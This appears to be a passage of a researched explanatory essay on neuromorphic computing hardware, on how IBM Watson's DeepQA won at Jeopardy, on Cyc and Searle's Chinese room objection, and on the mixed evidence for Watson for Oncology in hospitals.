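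Ye's design also depends on features of this particular model. For example, each neuron pauses after a spike for longer than the spike takes to arrive, so it never has two spikes in the queue. The neuron model is easier to change on Loihi 2. Special hardware therefore offers speed and convenience, but a connectome can run without it.

### Sensors, optimisation and equations

Gesture recognition is typical of what neuromorphic chips might do in small devices. A camera or microphone often detects nothing new, and a chip that does little work between events can save battery power. SpiNNaker2 is less suited to the smallest devices because it draws about 235 milliwatts even with its cores in sleep mode. Companies such as SynSense sell smaller chips designed for sensors.

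Optimisation means finding the best answer under given constraints. *Contemporary implementations of spiking bio-inspired neural networks* (2024) reports that Intel first tested the original Loihi on an optimisation problem, which was to reproduce an input from as few stored features as possible. On a spiking chip, neurons that represent competing features can inhibit one another until only a few stay active. The hardware also suits graph search, such as finding the shortest route between two points, because spikes can spread along the graph's links. *Road to scalability for efficient graph search on massively parallel neuromorphic hardware* (2026) explores this on SpiNNaker2.

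Solving physical equations is a less obvious use. Engineers often calculate how heat or stress spreads through an object by dividing it into small pieces and writing an equation for each one. Each piece affects only its neighbours, so the equations form a sparse network that can be translated into neurons and synapses. Sandia researchers did this on Loihi 2 in *Solving Sparse Finite Element Problems on Neuromorphic Hardware* (2025). The equations determine the connections, so the network doesn't need to learn and gains no skill beyond solving them.

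### Who has bought the machines

Most of the large machines are in universities and public laboratories, which use them mainly for research. Scientists can also use them without buying one. The graph-search team used SpiNNaker2 hardware through SpiNNcloud and a computing centre in Göttingen, and heise online reports that SpiNNcloud rents out time on its systems. In November 2025, a shared American research facility called THOR adopted a SpiNNaker2 system, whose size SpiNNcloud (2025) gives as 393 million neurons.

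There is good evidence from the buyers for two purchases. Sandia National Laboratories confirms in *Sandia Deploys SpiNNaker2 Neuromorphic System* (2025) that it installed a machine called Braunfels to explore uses in nuclear deterrence. The vendor estimates its size at 150 to 180 million neurons, according to insideHPC's *SpiNNcloud Deploys Brain-Inspired Supercomputer at Sandia* (2025). A March 2026 tender notice, *Neuromorphe Computing Hardware SpiNNaker2*, names the Jülich research centre as the buyer. Sparxity installed a machine called JUBIS there that October, and Peddie (2026) attributes its performance figures to the company in *Sparxity brings sparse computing to Jülich*.

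Sparxity also claims to have made more than 70,000 chips, installed 12 racks and won over 30 customers, according to *Dresden AI chipmaker Sparxity closes Series A, taking funding to $90M* (Stanciuc, 2026). JUBIS was worth several million dollars. The company says its revenue quadrupled between 2024 and 2025, but this growth is hard to judge without the starting amount.

The company changed its name in October 2026 to reflect a new focus on AI models that use only a small part of their network for each request. It hopes its next chips will run very sparse models up to 44 times faster. Sparxity's shift and IBM's earlier move from spikes to ordinary neural networks with NorthPole both suggest that running AI models cheaply is a larger market than simulating brains.

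### Why a billion neurons do not make a brain

A machine's neuron count is the maximum number of simple units it can update, and the wiring of a real brain can greatly reduce that maximum. At the density Wang and colleagues achieved, Hala Point would hold about 13 million fly neurons, or 96 fly brains.

Synapse count is a further constraint. *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2* (2025) gives Hala Point a maximum of 128 billion synapses, about 110 per neuron. At 2,000 synapses per neuron, the average used earlier for a human brain, 128 billion is enough for 64 million neurons, slightly fewer than a mouse has. Matching the synapse count of a human brain would take about 1,300 such machines.

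Even with enough memory, the builders would have no complete mammal connectome to load. The cortical benchmark uses random connections with realistic statistics. Senk and colleagues report that its standard activity measures stay the same if all the synapses between any given pair of neuron groups have the same strength. A brain stores much of what it has learned in differences between individual synapses, so a network that behaves the same without them can test a machine's speed but not whether the machine has learned anything.

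The networks with useful skills are much smaller or come from conventional AI. The gesture network has fewer than 8,000 neurons, and its skill comes from training on ordinary hardware, so moving it to a machine with a billion more neurons would not enable it to do a second task.

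## How Watson answered questions and won at Jeopardy

Watson ran on conventional processors and did not imitate neurons at any level. Its skill came from software that searched a large library of text and judged what it found. *Jeopardy!* tests both abilities. The host reads a clue phrased as a statement, and the first of three contestants to press a button afterwards may answer. A correct answer adds the clue's dollar value to the contestant's score and a wrong one subtracts it, so contestants who can't tell good guesses from bad ones will lose money.

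### From a clue to a set of scores

In *A framework for merging and ranking of answers in DeepQA*, part of a 2012 special issue of the *IBM Journal of Research and Development*, Gondek, Lally and colleagues discuss a clue from the category "World Travel". The joke in the clue is that people who want to visit "this country" can either fly into Sunan International Airport or not visit. The answer is North Korea. Ferrucci and colleagues describe the steps Watson applied to clues like this one.

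1. Watson parsed the sentence and looked for a word that gives the type of answer, here "country". About 12% of clues contain no such word, and Watson then had to infer the type from context.
2. It sent several queries to text search engines and databases. The text engines gave more weight to words that are rare in the library as a whole, so "Sunan" would count for far more than "visit".
3. It extracted possible answers from the results, such as the titles of articles and the names in passages. For a few types, including countries, it could also use a fixed list. A clue typically produced several hundred candidates.
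4. Some quick tests reduced these to about 100.
5. Watson searched again for each remaining candidate, adding the candidate to the words of the clue, to collect passages that might support it.
6. More than 50 scoring programs rated each candidate against the evidence.
7. A trained model merged the scores into a single confidence value for each candidate, and a strategy program decided whether to buzz.

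The library held encyclopedias, dictionaries, news reports and literary works. Before the match, the team's software expanded it with relevant passages from the web. If the third step missed the right answer, no later step could recover it, so the team tuned the search until the right answer was among the top 250 candidates for about 85% of clues.

The scoring programs looked for different kinds of evidence. For the question "He was presidentially pardoned on September 8, 1974", Watson might find a passage stating that Ford pardoned Nixon on that date. One program counts the words shared by the question and the passage, and another looks for similar sequences of words. Both give Ford and Nixon nearly the same score. A third program compares the grammar and favours Nixon, because the question asks who received the pardon. Other programs checked dates and places. Cervantes was the right answer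 to a clue about a tax collector in Andalusia in 1594, but Thoreau was a leading candidate until a date check found that he was born in 1817.

### Merging the scores

For the airport clue, the text evidence favours the wrong answer. Most sources mention that Sunan is in Pyongyang but not that it is in North Korea, so the programs that compare passages give "Pyongyang" high scores, although it isn't a country. The merging model has to weigh those scores against the evidence about answer type.

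Watson used logistic regression, which multiplies each score $x_m$ by a weight $\beta_m$, adds the results to a constant $\beta_0$, and converts the total $E$ into a confidence between 0 and 1:

$$E = \beta_0 + \sum_m \beta_m x_m, \qquad f(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-E}}.$$

The real model had 550 scores per candidate, but an example with two scores and invented numbers shows how it works. Suppose "Pyongyang" appears in three passages that score 0.6, 0.4 and 0.4. For many kinds of passage score, Watson counted the best passage in full, the second at half its value, the third at a quarter, and so on, so the combined passage score is $0.6 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.9$. "North Korea" appears in only one passage, which scores 0.2, but its type score is 0.9. In this example, the constant is −4, the weight for passages is 4 and the weight for type is 3.

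| Candidate | Calculation | $E$ | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyongyang | $-4 + 4(0.9) + 3(0)$ | −0.4 | 40% |
| North Korea | $-4 + 4(0.2) + 3(0.9)$ | −0.5 | 38% |
| North Korea, with evidence from Pyongyang | $-0.5 + 2(0.9)$ | 1.3 | 79% |

The first two rows would give the wrong answer by a small margin. Gondek and colleagues fixed this by transferring evidence from one candidate to another. If a candidate of the wrong type has a known relation to one of the right type (here, Pyongyang is located in North Korea), the model adds the first candidate's scores to the evidence for the second, with their own weights. With a weight of 2 in the example, North Korea wins easily. The confidences needn't add up to 100% because the model calculates each one separately.

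The model learned its weights from about 25,000 old clues with known answers, which produced 5.7 million pairs of a clue and a candidate answer. It ran in seven phases. Early phases discarded poor candidates and used different weights for different kinds of clue, such as puzzles and dates, and a later phase compared only the top five. Watson also combined different names for the same thing, such as "J.F.K." and "John F. Kennedy". In a practice game, it answered "sword" to a clue about King Arthur, then gave the related candidate "Excalibur" when the host asked for something more specific.

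The team also tried neural networks, decision trees and other methods, but logistic regression consistently worked better. The full seven-phase system was 4.5 percentage points more accurate than a single round of regression.

### When to buzz

A wrong answer loses as much money as a right one earns, so ignoring what the opponents do, Watson gains on average by buzzing when its confidence is above 50%. On a \$1,000 clue, buzzing earns an average of about \$580 at 79% confidence and loses an average of \$200 at 40%.

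The best threshold for winning also depends on the state of the game. *Watson's Lead Developer* (Gianchandani, 2011), a report on a talk by Ferrucci, explains that Watson used a higher confidence threshold when it was ahead and a lower one when it was behind. According to Murdock and Tesauro, in *Statistical Approaches to Question Answering in Watson*, the program simulated the rest of the game to decide whether to buzz near the end and how much to bet on the final clue. It also calculated where on the board it was most likely to find the Daily Doubles, hidden clues that let the player who finds them choose the stake.

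### Four years of tests

IBM already had a question-answering system called PIQUANT, which four people had spent six years building. It ranked among the top five or so in the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC) evaluations, a standard series of tests for such systems. In 2007 the team spent four weeks adapting it to *Jeopardy!* and tried it on 500 clues, of which it got 13% right.

Ferrucci and colleagues measured progress by precision, the share of attempted clues that a system gets right. Precision normally falls as a system attempts more clues, because the added answers have lower confidence.

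| System or player | Share of clues answered | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| PIQUANT, 2007 | 5% | 47% |
| PIQUANT, 2007 | 100% | 13% |
| Watson, end of 2008 | 70% | about 70% |
| Watson, 2010 | 70% | about 85% |
| Watson, final version | 100% | 71% |
| Typical human winner | 40–50% | 85–95% |
| Ken Jennings in his 74 wins | 62% | 92% |

The human figures are not directly comparable with the systems' figures, because people could answer only the clues they won the buzzer on, while the systems faced no opponents in these tests. Jennings probably knew the answers to many more than 62% of the clues.

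The Watson rows show the value of good confidence estimates. If Watson attempts 70 of 100 equal clues and gets 85% right, it gains about 49 clues' worth of money after subtracting its errors. If it attempts all 100 and gets 71 right, it gains only 42. The two rows are for different versions, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that Watson would have been right on only about four in ten of the clues it skipped.

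*Tools and Methods for Building Watson* (Brown, Epstein and colleagues, 2013) reports a final accuracy of 71.1% on 3,508 clues that neither the team nor the system had seen. The team removed parts of the system to find out where this accuracy came from. With all 50 evidence scorers removed, Watson still got 50.0% right. Removing only the 16 scorers that check the type of answer lowered accuracy by nearly 5 points, and removing any single scorer lowered it by less than 1 point. Watson therefore owed its accuracy to a good search followed by many small improvements, with no single insight about language contributing much.

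The team tested those improvements in more than 7,000 experiments. Before building a fix, they estimated how many clues it could affect, and they dropped ideas that would help with too few. For example, Watson could not tell whether "his" or "her" referred to the answer in a clue about *Ivanhoe*, but the team left the problem alone because such clues were extremely rare.

An early version of Watson took about two hours to answer one question on a single processor. IBM Research (2010) described the hardware for the match as 90 servers with 2,880 processor cores and 15 terabytes of memory. Watson answered in about three seconds on average, close to the 2.5 seconds you get by dividing two hours by 2,880, because it could work on different candidate answers and pieces of evidence at the same time.

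### The match and the Toronto error

Watson played against Jennings and Brad Rutter for a first prize of \$1 million. The combined scores from two games, broadcast from 14 to 16 February 2011, decided the match.

| | Watson | Ken Jennings | Brad Rutter |
|---|---|---|---|
| First game | \$35,734 | \$4,800 | \$10,400 |
| Second game | \$41,413 | \$19,200 | \$11,200 |
| Total | \$77,147 | \$24,000 | \$21,600 |

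Watson's best-known mistake came on the last clue of the first game. The category was "U.S. Cities", and the clue asked for a city whose largest airport is named for a World War II hero and whose second largest is named for a battle from that war. Jennings and Rutter both correctly wrote Chicago, but Watson answered Toronto, which is in Canada.

A person would use the category to rule out Toronto at once, but Watson treated categories as weak evidence. Gianchandani reports that the team had tried strict rules, which backfired. After Watson repeatedly failed to name a month in the category "Months of the Year", the team restricted its answers there to the twelve calendar months. Watson then missed a clue about Ramadan, the ninth month of the Muslim calendar. Watson had also learned from its training data that a category is often a poor guide to the type of answer. This policy is reasonable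 on average, but Watson could not recognise when to make an exception.

Watson's confidence in Toronto was only 14%, with Chicago at 11% and Omaha at 10%. It would have stayed silent on an ordinary clue, but every player has to answer the last one. It lost just \$947. Players bet before they see the clue, so the small bet reflected Watson's large lead and not, as some assume, doubt about Toronto.

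### How much buzzer speed mattered

Contestants may not buzz until the host has finished reading the clue and a light comes on. Anyone who presses early is locked out for about a quarter of a second. Watson received the clue as text and the signal to buzz electronically, and could press its button within about ten milliseconds. People need about two tenths of a second to react to the light. They can try to anticipate the light from the host's voice, which sometimes beats Watson but risks the lockout. Watson was also vulnerable on very short clues, because the signal could come before it had finished computing.

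Jennings wrote in *Slate* after the match that games between good human players usually go to whoever buzzes faster, and that nobody could beat Watson to the buzzer. A rough calculation suggests he had a point. It assumes 60 clues of equal value. Watson tries for 70% of them and gets 85% of those right, as in the 2010 tests, while each opponent tries for all of them and gets 90% right.

- If Watson always wins the buzzer when it tries, it answers 42 clues and gains about 29 clues' worth of money after errors. The opponents share the other 18 and gain about 7 each.
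- If all three are equally fast, Watson answers only 14 clues and gains about 10. Each opponent answers 23 and gains about 18.

Speed alone would turn a clear defeat for Watson into a clear win. The calculation ignores bets and second attempts at a clue, and it overstates the humans' performance by assuming that they try to answer every clue. Still, the size of Watson's victory can't measure how much more it knew. Jennings and Rutter each answered both final clues correctly, while Watson answered one, and although two clues are only a small check, nobody has to buzz on them.

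Speed would have been useless without accuracy. Even on the 5% of clues where PIQUANT was most confident, it was wrong slightly more often than right, so winning every buzz would have lost it money. Buzzing quickly did not guarantee victory either. Ferrucci and colleagues report that Watson won only 64% of its early practice games against former contestants. The match is good evidence that a computer could answer difficult questions on many subjects about as reliably as strong players, but weaker evidence that it could answer them more reliably.

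### Text, databases and Cyc

Watson covered a wide range of subjects without a general system for representing knowledge. In AI, knowledge representation usually means storing facts in a form that a program can reason with, such as "Pyongyang is located in North Korea". Watson did use databases of such facts, but it could simply look up the answer in one for fewer than 2% of clues. The main obstacle was matching the wording of a clue to a relation in a database. Ferrucci and colleagues estimated that reliably detecting the most common relations would help with at most about 25% of clues.

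Before choosing a design, the team compared a simple text search with a simple database lookup. The text search got more clues right overall but gave little indication of which answers to trust. The database lookup was more reliable when it found a good match, but it seldom did. DeepQA combined the two methods. It drew most of its candidate answers and evidence from text, and used structured facts mainly to check types, dates and locations.

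Some of Watson's structured knowledge also came from text. Murdock and Tesauro describe PRISMATIC, a collection of relations that software extracted from a large body of writing. From many sentences that mention Aachen, for instance, the software recorded that people often call Aachen a city or a town and seldom a junction. These statistics help to check a candidate answer, but they don't define what a city is or what follows from being one. Each scoring program also kept its own set of types, because the team found this easier than making them all share one. Watson is therefore more accurately described as a system for finding and weighing evidence, most of it written for human readers, than as a general knowledge representation system.

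Cyc was a much more direct attempt to represent general knowledge. Douglas Lenat started the project in 1984 to give computers the common sense that encyclopedias leave out because every reader has it. His staff wrote facts and rules by hand in a formal language, and a program combined them to reach conclusions. In one of Lenat's examples, a user asks for a picture of someone smiling, and Cyc finds one with a caption about a man watching his daughter take her first steps. Cyc infers the smile from rules, including that parents love their children, that people are happy when those they love achieve something, and that happy people smile. A system that depends on finding similar words would have little evidence for choosing this picture, because the caption doesn't mention a smile.

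Over four decades, Cyc grew to tens of millions of facts and rules, and it could show each step of its reasoning. Companies and government agencies used it, and at the Cleveland Clinic it helped medical researchers turn questions in English into searches of patient records. But Lenat had expected that Cyc would eventually know enough to learn most of the rest by reading, and it never reached that point. Watson's team avoided hand-written knowledge for a related reason. The 200 most common types of answer accounted for less than half of the clues, so even careful work on all 200 would have left more than half of the clues uncovered.

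Cyc arguably represented general knowledge better than Watson did, but Watson was far better at answering questions about what people had already written down. Neither could reliably turn what it read into general-purpose knowledge.

### Searle's objection

A week after the broadcast, the philosopher John Searle argued in *The Wall Street Journal* that Watson had not understood the questions or its own answers, and did not know that it had won or even that it was playing a game. He was applying his Chinese room argument of 1980, in which he imagines himself in a room with a rulebook for manipulating Chinese characters. People pass in questions, and by following the rules he passes out good answers without understanding a word of Chinese. A computer running a program also only manipulates symbols according to rules, so Searle concludes that running a program can't be enough for understanding.

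One reply to Searle is that the man in the room is only part of a system that also includes the rulebook and the stored symbols, and the whole system might understand Chinese even if he doesn't. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors, so that he contained the whole system, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Critics reply that this assumes what Searle needs to prove, since the man might then be running a second process whose understanding he can't report.

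Others accept that the room lacks understanding but say this is because its symbols have no connection to the world. They argue that a robot that could see, move and use words for what it encountered might understand them. Searle responds that cameras only supply more symbols. Even if he is wrong about robots, the argument gives little reason to think Watson understood language, because it had no senses and its words were connected only to other words.

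A third reply imagines a program that simulates every neuron of a Chinese speaker. Searle says this would copy only the pattern of activity, not the causal powers of the brain that produce understanding. If he is right, even a perfect emulation of a human brain would not understand anything merely because it ran the right program. His argument is therefore no reason to prefer brain emulation to Watson as a route to general AI.

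The argument also doesn't settle what a machine can do. Searle assumes that the man in the room gives perfect answers, so a system could lack understanding in Searle's sense and still carry out every intellectual task that people can. General AI as defined here requires only the ability to carry out those tasks. Searle may be right that nothing in Watson understood what it was saying, and it is hard to find anyone who seriously claimed otherwise. That is a reason not to call Watson a mind, but it doesn't show which tasks Watson could or couldn't do.

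A more practical kind of misunderstanding did limit Watson. Gianchandani gives two examples from its development. One clue quoted Daniel Webster on government "made for", "made by" and "answerable to" a group, and Watson answered "no one" instead of "people". Another clue played on the idea that the end of something in 1918 deserved an exclamation point, and Watson answered "a sentence" instead of World War I. In both cases, Watson failed to work out what the speaker meant. Engineers can measure and reduce such errors without settling the philosophical question.

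### Moving to other tasks

DeepQA was more general than the version that played *Jeopardy!*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Watson’s DeepQA Architecture*, DeepQA learned how far to trust the results of other programs and assumed nothing about how those programs worked. Engineers could therefore add or replace parts and retrain the model that combined them.

Ferrucci and colleagues tested DeepQA on the TREC questions, which use simpler language than *Jeopardy!* clues. In 2008 the existing system got about 35% right. The team then added parts of PIQUANT and another older system to recognise the types of answer common in TREC, and retrained the ranking model on TREC questions. This took a few weeks and raised accuracy above 60%, while both older systems scored below 50%. When the team repeated the experiment in 2010, the improved DeepQA scored 51% before adaptation and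 67% after.

The result is good evidence that the architecture could be reused. Even without adaptation, improvements made for *Jeopardy!* had raised the TREC score from 35% to 51%. But the two tasks were similar, since both require short factual answers that someone has already written down. The team also had components that other people had built for TREC and a supply of training questions with known answers, and might have neither for a new profession or a different kind of task.

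Even within *Jeopardy!*, some categories needed their own programs. In "Rhyme Time", the answer consists of two rhyming words, such as "soccer locker" for the place where Pelé keeps his ball. Watson had to split the clue in two, answer each half and look for a pair that rhymed. Prager, Brown and Chu-Carroll describe such procedures for a small percentage of clues in *Special Questions and techniques*. Puzzles made up only 2 to 3% of all clues, but they usually came five at a time, so a player who missed a whole category could lose the game.

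Watson could make small adjustments by itself during play. After the first answers in a category, it tried to infer what type of answer the remaining clues required. This was a limited form of learning from new examples, within a task its designers had already set up. When the task changed, people had to find the sources, write any special procedures and prepare the training questions. Experts could adapt the method to new question-answering tasks with moderate work, but Watson did not learn those tasks on its own, as a general AI would have to.

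## Watson in hospitals and in business

IBM's engineers had adapted DeepQA to another set of short factual questions in a few weeks, but medicine was a much bigger change. *Watson* (Ferrucci, Levas and colleagues, 2013) set out a plan for a system that would gather evidence to help doctors make decisions. According to Best Practice AI, IBM had already signed a deal with Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York in March 2012 to develop a commercial product for choosing cancer treatments.

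### From clues to patients

The answer to a quiz clue usually appears in some document. In *WatsonPaths*, Lally, Bagchi and colleagues (2017) show why patients' cases are different, using the example of a 32-year-old woman with type 1 diabetes and failing kidneys. Her haemoglobin is low, but her red blood cells look normal. No document in the library describes her, so a doctor has to combine several general facts to explain her condition: low haemoglobin indicates anaemia, the kidneys produce a hormone called erythropoietin, and a lack of that hormone causes this kind of anaemia.

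WatsonPaths was IBM's research system for such cases.

1. It picked out the relevant facts in the description, such as symptoms and test results.
2. It asked Watson short questions about them, for example what type 1 diabetes causes.
3. It linked the facts, Watson's answers and the possible diagnoses in a graph, and used Watson's confidence in each answer as the initial strength of the link.
4. It calculated which diagnosis the graph as a whole supported best.

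Lally and colleagues tested WatsonPaths on 500 new multiple-choice questions from medical exam preparation. Guessing would get about 20% right, and a simple text search got 31%. A version of Watson adapted to medicine got 42%, and WatsonPaths got 48%. On the 156 questions that asked directly for a diagnosis, the adapted Watson got 54% and WatsonPaths got 64%. The quiz version of Watson had got 71% of *Jeopardy!* clues right without options to choose from. The questions differ too much for an exact comparison, but Watson's method worked less well when the answer had to be inferred.

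The software was weak at the first step, finding only 65% of the facts and relations that medical students had marked as relevant, and 29% of what it picked out was wrong. Exam questions are also far tidier than hospital notes.

### How Watson for Oncology learned what to recommend

Watson for Oncology, which IBM sold to hospitals, relied on people to do much of the reading of patient records. Coiera (2018, *Journal Review*) found in the appendix to one study that the system's input was a list of patient features that two doctors had extracted from the records by hand. He suspected that the system was, at its core, a statistical program for matching such lists to treatments. IBM said that the software could extract substantial information from records, though a clinician had to check it.

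The recommendations came from a couple of dozen doctors at Sloan Kettering. Scientific American's *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, a reprint of a 2017 investigation by the medical news site STAT, describes a training session on bladder cancer. Three oncologists and five IBM engineers went through possible cases and sorted the treatments for each into green (recommended), orange (for consideration) and red (not recommended). For patients whose cancer had persisted through six rounds of chemotherapy, little evidence supported any option, but the doctors still had to choose colours. In later sessions, they reinforced the training with real Sloan Kettering cases.

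None of this training used outcomes, such as how long patients had lived. The quiz version of Watson had learned from old clues with known answers. The medical equivalent would be the treatment that would have worked best for each patient, but nobody can observe that directly, because each patient goes through only one course of treatment. Watson learned from the specialists' preferences instead. Andrew Seidman, one of the lead trainers, defended this as the next best thing to randomised trials, given how many patients the hospital had treated. That is reasonable, but a system trained this way cannot discover a better treatment than its trainers would choose.

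By the end of 2015, IBM had also loaded the system with nearly 15 million pages of medical text, according to *The impact of artificial intelligence in medicine on the future role*. The software used this library only to find articles supporting its recommendations, not to generate them. When Taewoo Kang, a breast cancer surgeon in South Korea, asked about patients whose cancer had not reached the lymph nodes, Watson sometimes recommended a drug that he normally used only when it had. The supporting study was about patients whose cancer had reached the lymph nodes, and Watson could not explain why it had chosen the drug.

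### How often Watson agreed with doctors

Most research on Watson for Oncology measured concordance, the share of cases in which its advice matched the doctors' choice. Wu, Aseem and colleagues (2026) found 26 such studies in their systematic review, *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making*. Of these, 23 used old cases. The table shows a selection from the review. A tumour board is a panel of specialists who discuss each case. "Overall" usually counts a match with either a green or an orange treatment.

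| Country | Cancer | Patients | Compared with | Green only | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | Breast | 638 | Tumour board | 62% | 93% |
| China | Breast | 1,301 | Usual practice | 25% | 69% |
| China | Metastatic breast | 102 | Tumour board | 18% | 28% |
| South Korea | Breast | 95 | Usual practice | – | 23% |
| China | Colorectal | 250 | Tumour board | 81% | 91% |
| South Korea | Colorectal | 656 | Tumour board | 49% | 66% |
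| China | Lung | 149 | Tumour board | 42% | 66% |
| South Korea | Stomach | 65 | Tumour board | 42% | 88% |
| China | Stomach | 42 | Tumour board | – | 12% |
| Thailand | Breast, lung, colon, rectal | 313 | Usual practice | – | 60–86% |

The best-known result came from a hospital in Bengaluru, India. *Watson for Oncology and breast cancer treatment recommendations* (Somashekhar, Sepúlveda and colleagues, 2018) compared Watson's advice in 2016 with decisions the hospital's tumour board had made between 2014 and 2016. Because treatments had changed in the meantime, the board then reconsidered every case on which it had disagreed with Watson. Four of the eleven authors worked for IBM or had retired from it.

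Coiera points out that the second review could only raise agreement, since the board never reconsidered the cases on which it had agreed with Watson. At the first comparison, agreement was 73%, and the board chose a green treatment in only 46% of cases. The second review was blinded and some treatments had changed, so part of the rise to 93% is probably genuine, but the study can't show how much. The study also left out four rare types of breast cancer that Watson had not been trained to treat.

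*A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021) pooled nine studies with 2,463 patients. It reports an overall concordance of 81.5%, based on the eight studies with suitable data, though its own counts by stage of disease add up to 84%. Concordance across all nine studies was 52.7% when only green treatments were counted. The pooled figures hide large differences. The 58% for stomach cancer, for example, combines 88% at the Korean hospital with 12% in the Chinese study. In that same Chinese study, Watson agreed with the doctors on 23 of the 24 patients with ovarian cancer.

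Much of the variation came from local circumstances, so to a large extent the studies measured how closely local practice resembled practice in New York. China had not yet approved a class of drugs that Watson recommended for metastatic breast cancer. In the Chinese lung cancer study, adding two drugs that Chinese doctors commonly use would have raised concordance from 66% to 93%, according to Zhou and colleagues. In an unpublished Danish study, oncologists at one hospital agreed with Watson in only about 33% of cases, and the hospital did not buy the system. The centre's director complained that Watson gave too much weight to American studies.

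### What concordance cannot show

Agreement between Watson and a tumour board does not prove that their recommendation is right. In South Korea, for example, concordance for patients with metastatic colorectal cancer was 64% while health insurance did not cover a newer group of drugs called biologics. Once insurance covered them, doctors switched, but Watson kept recommending the older chemotherapy, and concordance fell to 20%. Doctors had earlier agreed with Watson partly because their patients could not afford biologics.

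Concordance can also be high because doctors follow Watson's advice. At a hospital in Mongolia's capital that had no cancer specialists, doctors followed its suggestions nearly 100% of the time. This may well have been Watson's most valuable use, since the alternative was treatment by generalists with little cancer training, but the figure doesn't show whether the advice was right.

A study of 88 American breast cancer cases, included in the review by Wu and colleagues, measured how Watson's advice influenced doctors. Breast cancer specialists agreed with Watson in 81% of cases whether or not they had seen its advice. Blood cancer specialists agreed in 61% of cases without the advice and 89% with it. Watson's advice can evidently bring doctors from another field closer to its recommendations. Whether patients benefit depends on the quality of those recommendations, which the study did not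 test.

A few studies did measure survival. In a Chinese study of 235 patients with stomach cancer, those whose treatment matched Watson's advice survived for an average of 30 months, compared with 16 months for the others. But doctors often depart from standard treatment because a patient is old, frail or very ill, and such patients tend to die sooner whatever treatment they receive. Wu and colleagues raise this problem for a similar result in colorectal cancer, where patients with advanced disease had poorer survival and their treatment matched Watson's advice less often. Only a randomized trial could separate the effect of following Watson's advice from the effect of the patients' health.

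IBM had not run a randomised trial of Watson when STAT investigated in 2017. Andrew Norden, who had recently left his job as a deputy health chief at IBM, argued that nobody had run a randomised trial of parachutes either, because their value is obvious. The comparison is weak because a jumper without a parachute almost certainly dies, whereas cancer patients without Watson still had doctors. Any benefit from Watson might therefore be small, and harmful advice could outweigh it.

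High concordance also does not require much intelligence. EasyOncology, a German program that follows a decision tree based on treatment guidelines, matched a tumour board in 99% of 1,873 prostate cancer cases, though its task was narrower than Watson's.

### The MD Anderson project

MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston, part of the University of Texas, began its own project with IBM in 2012 to build the Oncology Expert Advisor. The system was meant to analyse the records of patients with leukaemia or lung cancer, suggest care and match patients to clinical trials. TMC's *IBM Watson Joins MD Anderson in Cancer Fight* (2014) introduced the project by invoking the first moon landing.

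The university made its audit public on 31 January 2017. The Cancer Letter's *Audit* (2017) reports that MD Anderson had by then spent \$62.1 million and avoided the university's normal purchasing rules. According to a news report reposted by MacSurfer, most of the agreements with IBM and the consultancy PwC, which was to write a business plan, had not gone through competitive bidding. No doctors were using the system in ordinary care. Open Minds' *University Of Texas Ends Cancer Collaboration Project With IBM* adds that nobody had updated it to work with the hospital's new patient record system, so it could not use current data.

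Accounts differ on how the project ended. *4 reasons MD Anderson put IBM Watson on hold*, in Becker's Hospital Review, says the hospital suspended it. In *More Trainwreck Thoughts*, the analyst Thomas Dinsmore says IBM pulled out in September 2016 and blames poor leadership. IBM called the pilot a success and said the hospital could probably have taken it further. The audit is strong evidence of bad management but very weak evidence about the technology, because the auditors did not evaluate whether the system worked.

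Lynda Chin, who led the project, gave STAT a more technical explanation. Her team spent many hours trying to get Watson to cope with the acronyms, shorthand and mistakes in medical records. They also had too few patients to find new patterns in how people respond to treatment. Even 10,000 people with lung cancer is not a large number, she said. If ten subtypes and ten treatments were spread evenly among them, each combination would have only 100 patients.

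### "Unsafe and incorrect" advice

In July 2018 STAT reported on slides that Watson Health's deputy chief health officer had presented inside IBM the previous summer. KFF Health News' *Supercomputer Watson Gave Erroneous And Unsafe Cancer Treatment Advice For Patients* quotes their main finding, that IBM's medical specialists and customers had identified "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations". IBM was promoting the product to hospitals around the world at the time.

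According to the slides, the errors came largely from Watson's training. Engineers and Sloan Kettering doctors used a small number of hypothetical cases instead of real patient data and relied on the views of a few specialists, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *IBM’s Watson recommended ‘unsafe and incorrect’ cancer treatments, STAT report finds*. But IBM had said publicly that the recommendations were based on data from real patients, as Advisory Board's *IBM's Watson recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' treatments for cancer patients, investigation reveals* (2018) reports. Both accounts could be partly true, since the training sessions STAT attended in 2017 were to use invented scenarios first and real cases later.

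Invented cases are a sensible way to start because they can cover situations that rarely occur, but they include only the complications their writers think of. Real patients also have other illnesses, previous treatments and temporary abnormalities. Zhou and colleagues describe a patient with colon cancer for whom Watson ruled out a standard drug combination because of one poor kidney test. The doctors suspected the problem was temporary, repeated the test a week later and then used the combination.

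Morris (2018), in *Some Cancer Treatment Recommendations From IBM’s Watson Were Unsafe, Report Finds*, reports that the errors dated from two years earlier and that no patients were harmed. IBM replied that the system could now help with 13 cancers, that 230 hospitals used it and that it had supported the care of more than 84,000 patients. Those numbers describe how widely hospitals had adopted Watson and don't show whether its advice was safe.

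### The sale, and a name for many products

IBM built its health division partly by buying data companies. Telecare Aware's *IBM Watson Health’s stumble and possible fall* puts the cost of four of them at \$4 billion. In 2022 IBM sold the division to Francisco Partners, a private equity firm, which renamed it Merative. The sale suggests that the business had disappointed IBM, but it is weak evidence of how well Watson for Oncology worked, because the division sold many other products.

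IBM also used the Watson name outside medicine. Forbes' *IBM's Watson Now Tackles Clinical Trials At MD Anderson Cancer Center* mentions a version for call centres, and The Daily Dot lists work in insurance and law, as well as an assistant on the International Space Station. Even within health care, IBM sold separate packages for genetic analysis and for matching patients to trials, and it told STAT that the MD Anderson project was separate from Watson for Oncology.

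The shared name confused people, perhaps including IBM's own executives. When STAT asked whether training by a single hospital biased the advice, Deborah DiSanzo, the head of Watson Health, said the amount of data removed any bias. That was wrong for Watson for Oncology, and IBM later said she had meant Watson in general. Some users were mistaken too. The chief executive of a New Jersey hospital group believed the system drew on how doctors around the world treat colon cancer and what had worked best.

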